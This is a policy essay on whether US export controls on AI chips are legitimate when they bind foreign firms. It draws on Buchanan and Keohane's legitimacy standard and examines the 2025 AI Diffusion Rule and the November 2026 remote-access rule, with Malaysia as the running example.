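# The legitimacy of AI compute oversight by chip-producing states

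## What supplier states control, and what makes control legitimate

AI compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Supplier states are the few whose firms can carry out the hardest steps in making these chips, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Recipient states are the countries that depend on them for advanced chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used its position to decide who abroad may buy the chips, focusing first on China and later on buyers in many other countries as well. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules.

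Some of these rules apply to people who had no say in making them. A Malaysian data-centre company has no vote in US elections, yet it now needs a US licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer. The question of legitimacy is whether the US government has a moral right to impose that requirement. That question remains open even if the requirement is lawful, works well and serves a good end.

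### The chip supply chain

Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, above all because very few firms can make them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas a chip is a physical object that a supplier can keep from a buyer. Regulators can also count chips and detect large installations by their size and electricity use.

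US firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips, mostly with US software. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then builds the circuits on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, usually makes the most advanced chips. Foundries use lithography machines to print the circuit patterns with light, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Japanese firms make much of the other equipment in the factory. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory.

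No state makes an advanced chip alone. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study of export-control law from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the finished product reaches its user. Each supplier state could in principle block the chain at its own step, and some have done so. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both began to require licences for exports of certain chipmaking machines. But the US government has by far the longest reach. CSIS found that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the rule that lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security control goods made in other countries. Firms in the other supplier states must therefore follow American rules as well as those of their own governments.

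### How a US rule gets from Taiwan to Malaysia

That rule is the foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under US export regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose equipment is such a product. The bureau has written several versions for different goods and buyers, and gathered them into one section of its regulations in February 2022. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2022), these rules determine whether a foreign item is subject to US regulations. Whether a sale needs a licence is a separate question, and many sales don't need one.

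Suppose that a Malaysian company orders servers for a new data centre. A foundry in Taiwan makes the AI chips, a Taiwanese manufacturer mounts them in servers, and the servers ship to Malaysia. Nothing passes through the United States, but BIS still claims authority over the chips because they are direct products of the American design software and machines that the foundry used. The version of the direct product rule for advanced computing chips applies to every destination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a chip remains subject to the regulations after assembly into a foreign server.

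The second step is the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required sellers since 19 November 2026 to get one before sending advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. BIS decides case by case, considering among other things how well the destination's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. American-owned data centres in these countries can receive the same chips without a licence if the seller files monthly reports.

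BIS continues to regulate the chips after delivery. If the Malaysian owner later starts renting a significant volume of computing power to a company with a Chinese parent, it must apply to BIS for a licence. This is an end-use rule, which limits what a buyer may do with a good it already has.

US officials can threaten to cut off a Taiwanese factory from American supplies, though they cannot send in inspectors with police powers. The Entity List is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) register of people, companies and institutions that it considers a danger to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods subject to US regulations needs a licence. Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) that foreign chip firms obey because a listing would threaten the survival of most of them.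 He overstates the legal effect when he writes that no American may do business with a listed firm, since the list requires licences and does not ban all business. But his practical point holds, because a foundry could not operate for long without American software and spare parts. For certain listed firms, set out in a BIS table, the bureau also applies a special version of the product rule that covers foreign-made goods being sent to them. BIS now threatens governments too, saying that it may respond to a country's tolerance of evasion with import restrictions, a lower rank in the US export-control system and listings of the firms involved.

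### What legitimacy is

Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for whoever might govern compute, and define the word as "(ideally legitimate) authorities". The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane supply the most useful vocabulary for discussing what makes an authority legitimate. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they call an institution legitimate when it has the right to rule, meaning the right to issue rules and try to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience, rewarding obedience, or both.

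A right to rule involves more than permission to act. Buchanan and Keohane hold that the people under a legitimate institution have "content-independent" reasons to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them. These reasons apply whether or not people like a given rule. A club member who has agreed to the rules, for example, has such a reason to follow one he thinks silly. If BIS is legitimate towards the Malaysian company, the company has some moral reason to comply with a licence condition that it considers mistaken. If BIS is not, the company may still comply out of prudence or because it shares BIS's worry about China's army, but it does not wrong BIS by looking for a way round the condition. A body's legitimacy deficit is the gap between the power it exercises over others and its moral right to exercise that power.

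Legitimacy is easy to confuse with legality, effectiveness, popularity and justice. BIS acts under a US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but even a perfect statutory basis would show only that Americans authorised BIS to act. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips that it could lawfully buy until October 2023, which suggests that the first US controls left a gap. Even fully effective controls would have shown only that the US had the power to restrict chips, without establishing its right to do so. Popularity is what Buchanan and Keohane call legitimacy in the sociological sense, the widespread belief that an institution has the right to rule, and that belief can be false. Justice is a higher standard than legitimacy. People disagree about what justice requires, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that withholding support from every imperfectly just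 institution would defeat justice itself, since progress towards it needs institutions that function. A chip regime could thus distribute compute unfairly and still be legitimate, up to a point.

### The objection that refusing to sell is not ruling

A defender of the chip controls can argue that they raise no question of legitimacy, because nobody has a right to buy an American chip. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell a knife does not govern the customer, who keeps every liberty he had before. On this view, states are in the same position. Kumar himself grants on Völkerrechtsblog that international law recognises each state's right to control what leaves its territory and puts only modest limits on that right. The defender can add that a seller who may refuse to sell may also set terms, including terms on resale and use, because an offer with terms gives the buyer an option that a refusal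 would not.

The buyer's need does not obviously change this. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning an institution a duty merely because it can help and nobody else is helping. On this view, the Malaysian company that dislikes American conditions can complain about the bargain but not about authority.

This argument is right for one class of cases. When the Dutch government denies ASML a licence to export a machine, it is ordering a Dutch company under Dutch law. The foreign customer loses a trading partner but is not ordered to do anything. The same is true when BIS stops Nvidia from shipping a chip out of the United States. The foreign customers may have been treated unjustly, but under Buchanan and Keohane's definition nobody has ruled them.

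Re-export limits are harder to justify by consent, because a promise not to resell binds only the buyer who made it. Suppose the Malaysian company fails and another firm buys its servers from the liquidator. The second firm has promised nothing to anyone in the United States, but on Morrison Foerster's reading, the change-of-use control applies to whoever possesses the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. A defender can answer that the second firm knew about the restriction when it bought the servers, but knowing that someone claims authority over the chips is different from accepting that claim, which is the point in dispute.

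The date of sale matters for end-use rules. For deliveries since 19 November 2026, sellers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's approval, so the restriction can still be seen as a term of the sale. Chips already in place came with no such term. BIS had earlier advised that companies merely providing computing capacity fall outside its regulations, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators renting large volumes to Chinese-owned companies then got 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A seller who changes the terms after the buyer has paid is no longer refusing to sell. The defender may reply that the sanction is only a refusal to sell future chips. That is true, but it is also a penalty for breaking a rule, and imposing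 such penalties is half of what Buchanan and Keohane mean by ruling.

The objection is weakest when applied to third parties. Since October 2023 BIS has restricted foundries "wherever located" from sending chips to firms on the Entity List, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a foundry to get a US licence before it hands over certain advanced chips to a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so Washington can stop a deal that an Israeli firm and a Taiwanese foundry both want. In May 2025 BIS also warned in guidance that anyone who uses Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.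 That includes a Malaysian firm that installs the chips, which Huawei designs in China, without asking any American for anything.

Contributing to a chip's production cannot by itself settle which state may control its use, because every other contributor could make the same claim. A defender of American control could argue that nearly every advanced chip is made with some American tools, so the United States is perhaps always one of the sellers. But ASML's machines, Japanese equipment and Taiwanese fabrication go into the same chip, so by this reasoning the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments could each dictate what a Malaysian owner does with it. China has also given itself legal powers to control goods beyond its borders, according to CSIS, and few people who accept the argument from Washington would accept it from Beijing.

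A supplier state therefore moves from withholding to governing when it directs dealings in which nobody is asking it or its firms for anything, or when it uses refusal to punish disobedience to a general rule. This line is fairly clear, and most of the journey from Taiwan to Malaysia falls on the governing side. Cases near the line are less certain. For example, BIS's licence reviews reward governments that tighten their own export controls. This counts as ruling on Buchanan and Keohane's definition, but so would much ordinary foreign aid with conditions. A reader who finds the definition too broad here can drop this case and keep the others.

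### Consent, representation and benefit-sharing

If supplier states do rule foreigners, they need a right to do so. The oldest answer is consent. People can bind themselves, so authority over them is legitimate when they have agreed to it. Foreigners might agree to chip rules through a treaty, by signing an end-use statement or simply by buying the chips. But consent confers authority only if refusal was a real option. Buchanan and Keohane observe that a weak state hardly joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) voluntarily, given what it would lose by staying out. The consent of a buyer that can't get comparable chips elsewhere is doubtful for the same reason, and more so as the supplier's lead grows.

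According to the representation account, a rule's legitimacy depends on whether those who must live under it have a share in deciding it, directly or through people who answer to them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), Erman and Furendal argue that discussions of AI governance focus on good and bad outcomes and neglect procedure. They assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of existing global AI governance lacks properties necessary for legitimacy. Their conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which someone who thinks good results can confer authority will not accept. Even someone who accepts it must say whether the minimum voice is a vote, a seat, or a hearing before the decision.

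Under benefit-sharing, a supplier state that limits access to a dangerous good might owe the restricted states a guaranteed part of what the good can do, such as a fixed quota of compute for their universities and hospitals. Sastry and colleagues list the redistribution of AI development across countries among the possible uses of control over compute. Benefit-sharing is a weak basis for authority, because people can receive generous benefits from a ruler they never accepted, and a benefit that the giver may cancel next year is a favour rather than a right. It works better as a partial remedy, especially where the share is secure enough that recipients can plan on it.

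### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

None of the three accounts seems sufficient alone. Buchanan and Keohane reached the same position about global institutions such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They argue that state consent does not make an institution legitimate, because many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights, and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They also do not require every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states counts for more, and they presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But even this consent is not sufficient, because weak democracies often cannot refuse without serious harm to themselves, officials make many decisions that voters never see, and democratic governments tend to disregard the interests of foreigners.

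They also reject the opposite demand, that global institutions be democratic in the way states should be. No worldwide political structure exists that could give everyone an equal say, no global public debates common questions, and there is no agreement that a global democracy ought to exist. Insisting on global democracy would deny legitimacy to every institution now available and sacrifice their benefits.

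In place of both they propose what they call the Complex Standard. It keeps the ongoing consent of democratic states as a presumptive requirement and adds three substantive criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide goods that people could not otherwise get. If a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of transition, its claim weakens.
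- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must match its declared procedures and goals. One of their examples is the IMF of the 1990s, which relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. It might fail one and still be legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough and it were willing to correct itself.

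Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the criteria, and they may disagree about what it ought to be doing. Buchanan and Keohane therefore emphasize accountability, which in their analysis requires standards, information for judging performance against them, and someone able to penalize failure. They add that an institution can have all of this and still answer to the wrong people, as when the World Bank was for a long time highly accountable to its biggest donors. So those affected must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who gets to hold the institution to account. For that, the institution must publish reasons for its important decisions, and independent outside groups must be able to examine them.

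Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for multilateral bodies, whose design and major actions need the consent of states. They did not extend it to an office of one government, such as BIS, but applying it to BIS seems fair if the standard serves as a minimum. A regulator that began without any foreign consent can hardly need less justification than the WTO, and Buchanan and Keohane say that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating those institutions.

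The chip controls probably meet the first criterion, since a firm without the newest chips has not lost its physical security or liberty. Comparative benefit is less clear because BIS says its purpose is to protect US national security and foreign policy interests. Malaysians may gain from that protection, but BIS does not undertake to show that they do. The exemption for American-owned data centres bears on integrity because it may reflect a real difference in the risk of diversion, or it may favour American companies. Outsiders would need BIS's evidence to know which. BIS's accountability resembles the World Bank's because Congress, US courts and US voters can hold BIS to account, but Malaysians cannot.

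### Six questions for every case

Six questions summarize the accounts and the standard, and they apply to any rule that some states or bodies make for others.

1. **Who made the rule?** A single ministry, a club of suppliers and the UN Security Council start from different claims to speak for others.
2. **Whom does it bind?** The answer may include firms and governments that never dealt with the rule-maker. If it binds only the rule-maker's own citizens, the refusal-to-sell objection may succeed.
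3. **Did they agree?** Agreement counts in proportion to how freely they could have refused, and it matters whether a government, a company or a people gave it.
4. **Can they contest it?** BIS is taking comments on the November 2026 rule for 60 days, but the rule took effect on the day of publication. To object in that way is less than to have a right to reasons, a hearing or an independent review.
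5. **What do they get?** This covers both the general safety that a restriction may bring and any share of the restricted good, and one should compare them with what a feasible alternative would provide.
6. **Can the rule-maker change it at will?** In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to firms that listed companies own by half or more, and within six weeks it suspended the extension for a year, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes in *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). Firms under such a power have to watch the mood in Washington even in the years when BIS leaves them alone.

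## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: countries ranked without representation

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration limited how much AI compute most other countries could import over the next three years. BIS set the limits in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which most commentators call the Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It is still the clearest example of one state ranking all the others, because it covered the whole world and set numerical limits for most countries.

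### Three tiers

Earlier US rules required licences for AI chips going to China and a limited number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement to every destination, then relaxed it for some. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the regulatory text.

Eighteen allies had no cap. They were the other main supplier states (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands), nine other EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), and the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in these countries could receive chips for use there without a licence once they had signed a certificate that limited resale and certain uses. BIS would presumptively deny licence applications for the lowest-ranked countries,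 which were China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the others under a US arms embargo, together with Macau.

All remaining countries formed a middle tier. Each could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 through 2027. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached that total, and after that it would refuse them.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the middle tier put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. The list of 18 allies left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32, including Poland and the Baltic states. A country's low rank also applied to its companies abroad, so a firm with a data centre in Berlin could not use the licence exemption for Germany if its head office was in Poland.

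### What 790 million TPP buys

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when the rule came out, performs roughly 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The other limits in the rule convert in the same way.

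| Limit | TPP | H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each |
|---|---|---|
| One middle-tier country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after its government gave assurances | up to 1,580 million | up to 100,000 |
| Small orders by one buyer in one year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |

CSIS uses a slightly higher figure for the H100 and arrives at 49,901 chips. It estimates that they would have cost about $1.25 billion, and notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 older, weaker chips. So the cap left room for serious work. But it covered three years, and a country that used up its allocation in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more.

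Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer fit under the cap. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s. The total computing power stays the same, so CSIS's description of this as a shrinking allowance is slightly misleading. But a capped country's position would have weakened relative to the 18 allies, whose companies could go on buying. The cap also wasn't adjusted for population, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got the same allocation as Luxembourg.

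### Ways to exceed the cap

Small orders did not count towards a country's cap. A buyer could receive chips worth 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence if it certified its total and the seller notified the US Bureau of Industry and Security. US officials said most orders fell below this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations, according to the Khaleej Times.

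Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could also apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), an authorised company could place no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

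A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time. It had to meet US standards of physical and digital security and promise not to use the chips in ways that violated human rights. CSIS adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would look closely at the company's efforts to cut Chinese suppliers out of its operations. An authorised company could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, more than six times its whole country's basic allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips under either authorisation did not count towards the national cap.

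Under the last route, which was for governments, a middle-tier state could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent if it gave assurances to Washington. Shivam Kumar, on Völkerrechtsblog, describes these assurances as a commitment to align the state's export controls with American security standards. In late January 2025, the official list of governments that had given them was still empty (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025).

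These routes make the cap look more like a bargaining tool than a ration. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at a Washington advisory firm, told the Khaleej Times that BIS had designed the country caps to push companies into seeking authorisation. Authorised companies would have had to run their data centres by American rules.

### How BIS made the rule

The idea for the rule grew out of licensing talks with the United Arab Emirates. After the US government tightened its controls in 2023, the Emirati company G42 spent months negotiating for Nvidia chips. It eventually sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials found this process too slow to repeat country by country and wanted a standard system. The Diffusion Rule was more predictable but left countries less room to negotiate. Under the old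 method, the Emiratis had some influence, if only because they had money and an alternative supplier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent about a year preparing the AI Diffusion Rule. In the published text, BIS describes a policy process "with partners across the U.S. Government", and names the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once and invites comments afterwards. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and comments were due by 15 May. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until then, a delay that BIS justified partly as time for them to comment. Objections could therefore in principle have changed the rule before companies had to comply with most of it.

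The Federal Register entry from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) lists 67 comments. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule as a way to curb smuggling and compete with China. The US chip industry's association wanted BIS to reconsider the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). American policy institutes also commented, including IAPS in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

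Some objections came from countries placed below the top tier. The Czech Confederation of Industry argued that BIS did not need a new classification because its regulations already sorted countries into groups. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked BIS to treat the European Union as one unit and put all its members in the top tier. It objected that BIS had divided a bloc with a single market and increasingly shared defence interests.

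The Federal Register entry gives the number of comments but does not name the commenters, so it does not show whether any foreign government filed one. Export Compliance Daily does report that EU officials criticised the rule. A foreign government that filed a comment would have had the same standing as a trade association, able to submit arguments but not to vote on the rule.

### Unenforced, then rescinded

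On 13 May 2025, two days before the comment period ended, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Kumar mistakenly dates the formal rescission to that month. The mistake is easy to make because the department's announcement existed in two versions, one stating that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The department later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. In February 2026 BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review, and in March it withdrew the draft, according to Chemical Facility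 Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came in November 2026, in the document that introduced the remote-access rule, as WilmerHale reports. In that document, BIS states that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Any harm from the caps was therefore mostly to plans. CSIS judges that the rule would have hit Malaysia hardest, and cites projections that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. For four months, investors there had to plan for a cap that the next US administration might not keep.

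Malaysians had no more say in the rule's removal than in its creation. Even Congress did not get to review the decision not to enforce it. GAO concluded that this decision was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

### Affected or subjected

Political theorists have two main answers to who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects. The narrower all-subjected principle includes everyone the decision binds, which usually means those who must obey it or face a penalty. The two groups are nearly the same within one country, but often not across borders.

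If a data centre in Kuala Lumpur could not expand because of the rule, a student whose university rents computing power from it might see her research suffer. The rule would have affected her, but it placed no duty on her. The company that owns the data centre would have been subjected to the rule as well as affected by it, because it would have needed a US licence to transfer its chips to another firm inside Malaysia, unless an exception applied.

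The Malaysian government falls somewhere between the two. BIS gave it no orders, but offered a larger cap in exchange for changes to Malaysian export controls and claimed the right to stop Taiwanese factories from selling to Malaysian buyers once the country reached its cap. It is hard to maintain that Malaysia was only affected by a US refusal to sell when the seller is Taiwanese and would like to sell.

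The rule also bound countries above the middle tier. A German company faced no cap, but it had to promise not to pass its chips to firms from lower-ranked countries without BIS's permission. Germany was treated well, but like the middle-tier countries, it had no vote on the rule.

Both principles have awkward results. The all-affected principle would give a say to China's army, which was among the parties that the rule affected most. It is odd to suggest that BIS should have consulted the army about how to keep chips out of its hands. Counting only legitimate interests might avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which interests are legitimate, which would reopen the dispute.

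The all-subjected principle has the opposite problem, because harsher treatment can weaken people's claim to a say. If BIS had banned all direct sales to Malaysia instead of allowing them on conditions, Malaysians would have had fewer American conditions to obey and so a weaker claim. It seems wrong that a state could escape the demand for representation by cutting people off entirely.

We can reasonably combine the two by letting them support different claims. People affected by a decision can ask the decision-maker to hear them and consider their interests, while people bound by it can also ask for some share in making it. On that reading, the student had a claim to a hearing, through her government or her university, and the data-centre company also had a claim to some share in the decision. The comment docket let both write to BIS, which partly met the claim to a hearing but gave the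 company no share in the decision.

### Good results without a fair procedure

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, whose 2024 article criticised writers on AI governance for judging it by outcomes and neglecting procedure, start from the wider of the two principles. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they reason that because AI affects everyone, its development should arguably be under democratic control. They add that who should have a say depends on why one values democracy. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they warn that concentrated control by powerful states and corporations may entrench global hierarchies. They want structures that let the people affected by AI influence its regulation.

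The Diffusion Rule is a good test of their view because some of the countries it ranked stood to benefit. CSIS notes that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had previously needed a licence for any purchase, stood to gain from the small-order exception and the national allocations. If only outcomes mattered, these buyers would have had nothing to complain about. But they had no more say in the rule than the Malaysians who stood to lose from it, and BIS could have decided against them.

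Outcomes also cannot settle whether the rule was legitimate, because people disagree about which outcomes are good. BIS had to weigh a lower risk of smuggling against lost investment in Malaysia. Some Malaysians might have accepted that trade for a safer world, while others would have refused it. An American office made the choice for all of them, whether or not it chose well.

Someone who thinks good results can confer authority will still see no deficit here. But even that person should want some way for BIS to learn what burdens its rules impose abroad, since it cannot weigh burdens it doesn't know about.

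### Replies on behalf of BIS

BIS works for Americans. Congress gave it a duty to protect US national security, and American voters can punish a government that neglects that duty. If Malaysia could veto export rules, American voters would lose some control over their own officials. This argument is convincing for chips that leave American ports, but less so for chips transferred between Malaysian companies, because voters can only give their officials powers that they themselves have a right to use.

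American voters also had rather loose control over the rule. It came from an administration whose party had already lost the election. Nvidia and Oracle then lobbied hard against it, as the Carnegie Endowment describes. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, so for a while Malaysian interests had a powerful advocate in Washington. But Oracle was pursuing its own interests, and Malaysians had no power to replace it if it represented theirs badly.

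A second defence is that no global electorate exists. Buchanan and Keohane's standard already allows for that, but it still includes the consent of democratic states. The middle tier contained many democracies, including India, Poland and Portugal, and BIS could have consulted their governments before issuing the rule.

States can discuss AI governance in an international forum even without a world electorate. The UN General Assembly has already set up a Global Dialogue on the subject, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, propose a framework centred on the UN. Many contributors to their report came from Chinese companies and research bodies, so it is not neutral on American export controls. A UN dialogue would have no power over BIS's licences.

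The best defence of the ranking is that it may have reflected the risk of chips being diverted to Chinese companies, rather than a judgement about whose people mattered more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. CSIS infers that BIS favoured allies whose export controls and enforcement resembled America's own, which would explain why some loyal allies missed the top tier. Malaysia fits this account fairly well, since ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of capacity there by 2027.

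The caps matched the risk of diversion only loosely. Switzerland and Yemen had the same cap, though they surely did not pose the same risk. The rule also had aims beyond preventing diversion. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it essential that "the world’s AI runs on American rails". According to CSIS, the rule was also meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. A country might accept limits that stop smuggling and still object to limits that keep it behind.

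Diversion risk is nonetheless a good reason to deny middle-tier governments a veto, because a government whose economy profits from careless sales has an interest in weak checks. The risk is a much poorer reason not to consult them. Polish officials could have shown BIS how they enforce export controls, or explained what it would mean to police chips crossing from Germany into Poland inside a single market. BIS might then have moved Poland to the top tier, or it might have had a better answer when DIGITALEUROPE asked why Poland was not already in it.

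## The November 2026 remote-access rule: is buying a chip consent?

The remote-access rule, which replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, has no country caps. It attaches conditions to the chips, and sellers must tell many buyers about those conditions. Defenders of American authority can therefore argue that foreign companies consent to obey the rule when they buy the chips knowing the terms. If that is right, it matters much less that foreigners had no vote on the rule, because each company accepted it for itself.

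### How the rule works

For years Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in a data centre abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls in this way. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The bureau says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule came days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

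The rule's central provision applies worldwide. A supplier needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (National Law Review, 2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Cambodia.

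BIS adds up the computing power across data centres that work as a single system. Suppose a company in Frankfurt rents 500 H100s to a Chinese video firm. That number is below the threshold, but if the company's linked site in Madrid rents the same firm another 300, the total reaches 12.6 million TPP and the licence requirement applies. Katten notes that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners could therefore trigger the requirement because of its clients.

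A supplier "knows" about a restricted use if it is aware of a high probability of one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows. In practice, data centres that want chips have to investigate their own customers. The main exception is for computing power that companies use only to recommend products or content, though the supplier must still file a report.

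BIS treats a later change to a restricted use as a "transfer" of the chips, which needs a licence even if the chips stay in the same rack. According to Jones Day, the notice that suppliers must send with unlicensed shipments has to state that the company making the change must obtain that licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese and other listed firms above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027.

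The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. WilmerHale points out that American-owned recipients are exempt from this requirement but not from the worldwide control on renting. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence but still needs one to rent large volumes to a Chinese firm. A Malaysian-owned competitor may need a licence for both. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* cites an adviser to AI companies who expects the rule to hurt telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips, and to affect those that rent from American cloud providers less.

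### Reactions in Malaysia, Singapore and China

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, stated the consent argument himself. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," he told reporters, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. He also said the government was still asking Washington what the rule required and would pass the answer to all 117 approved data-centre projects. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, promised that Malaysia would comply. Malaysia had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

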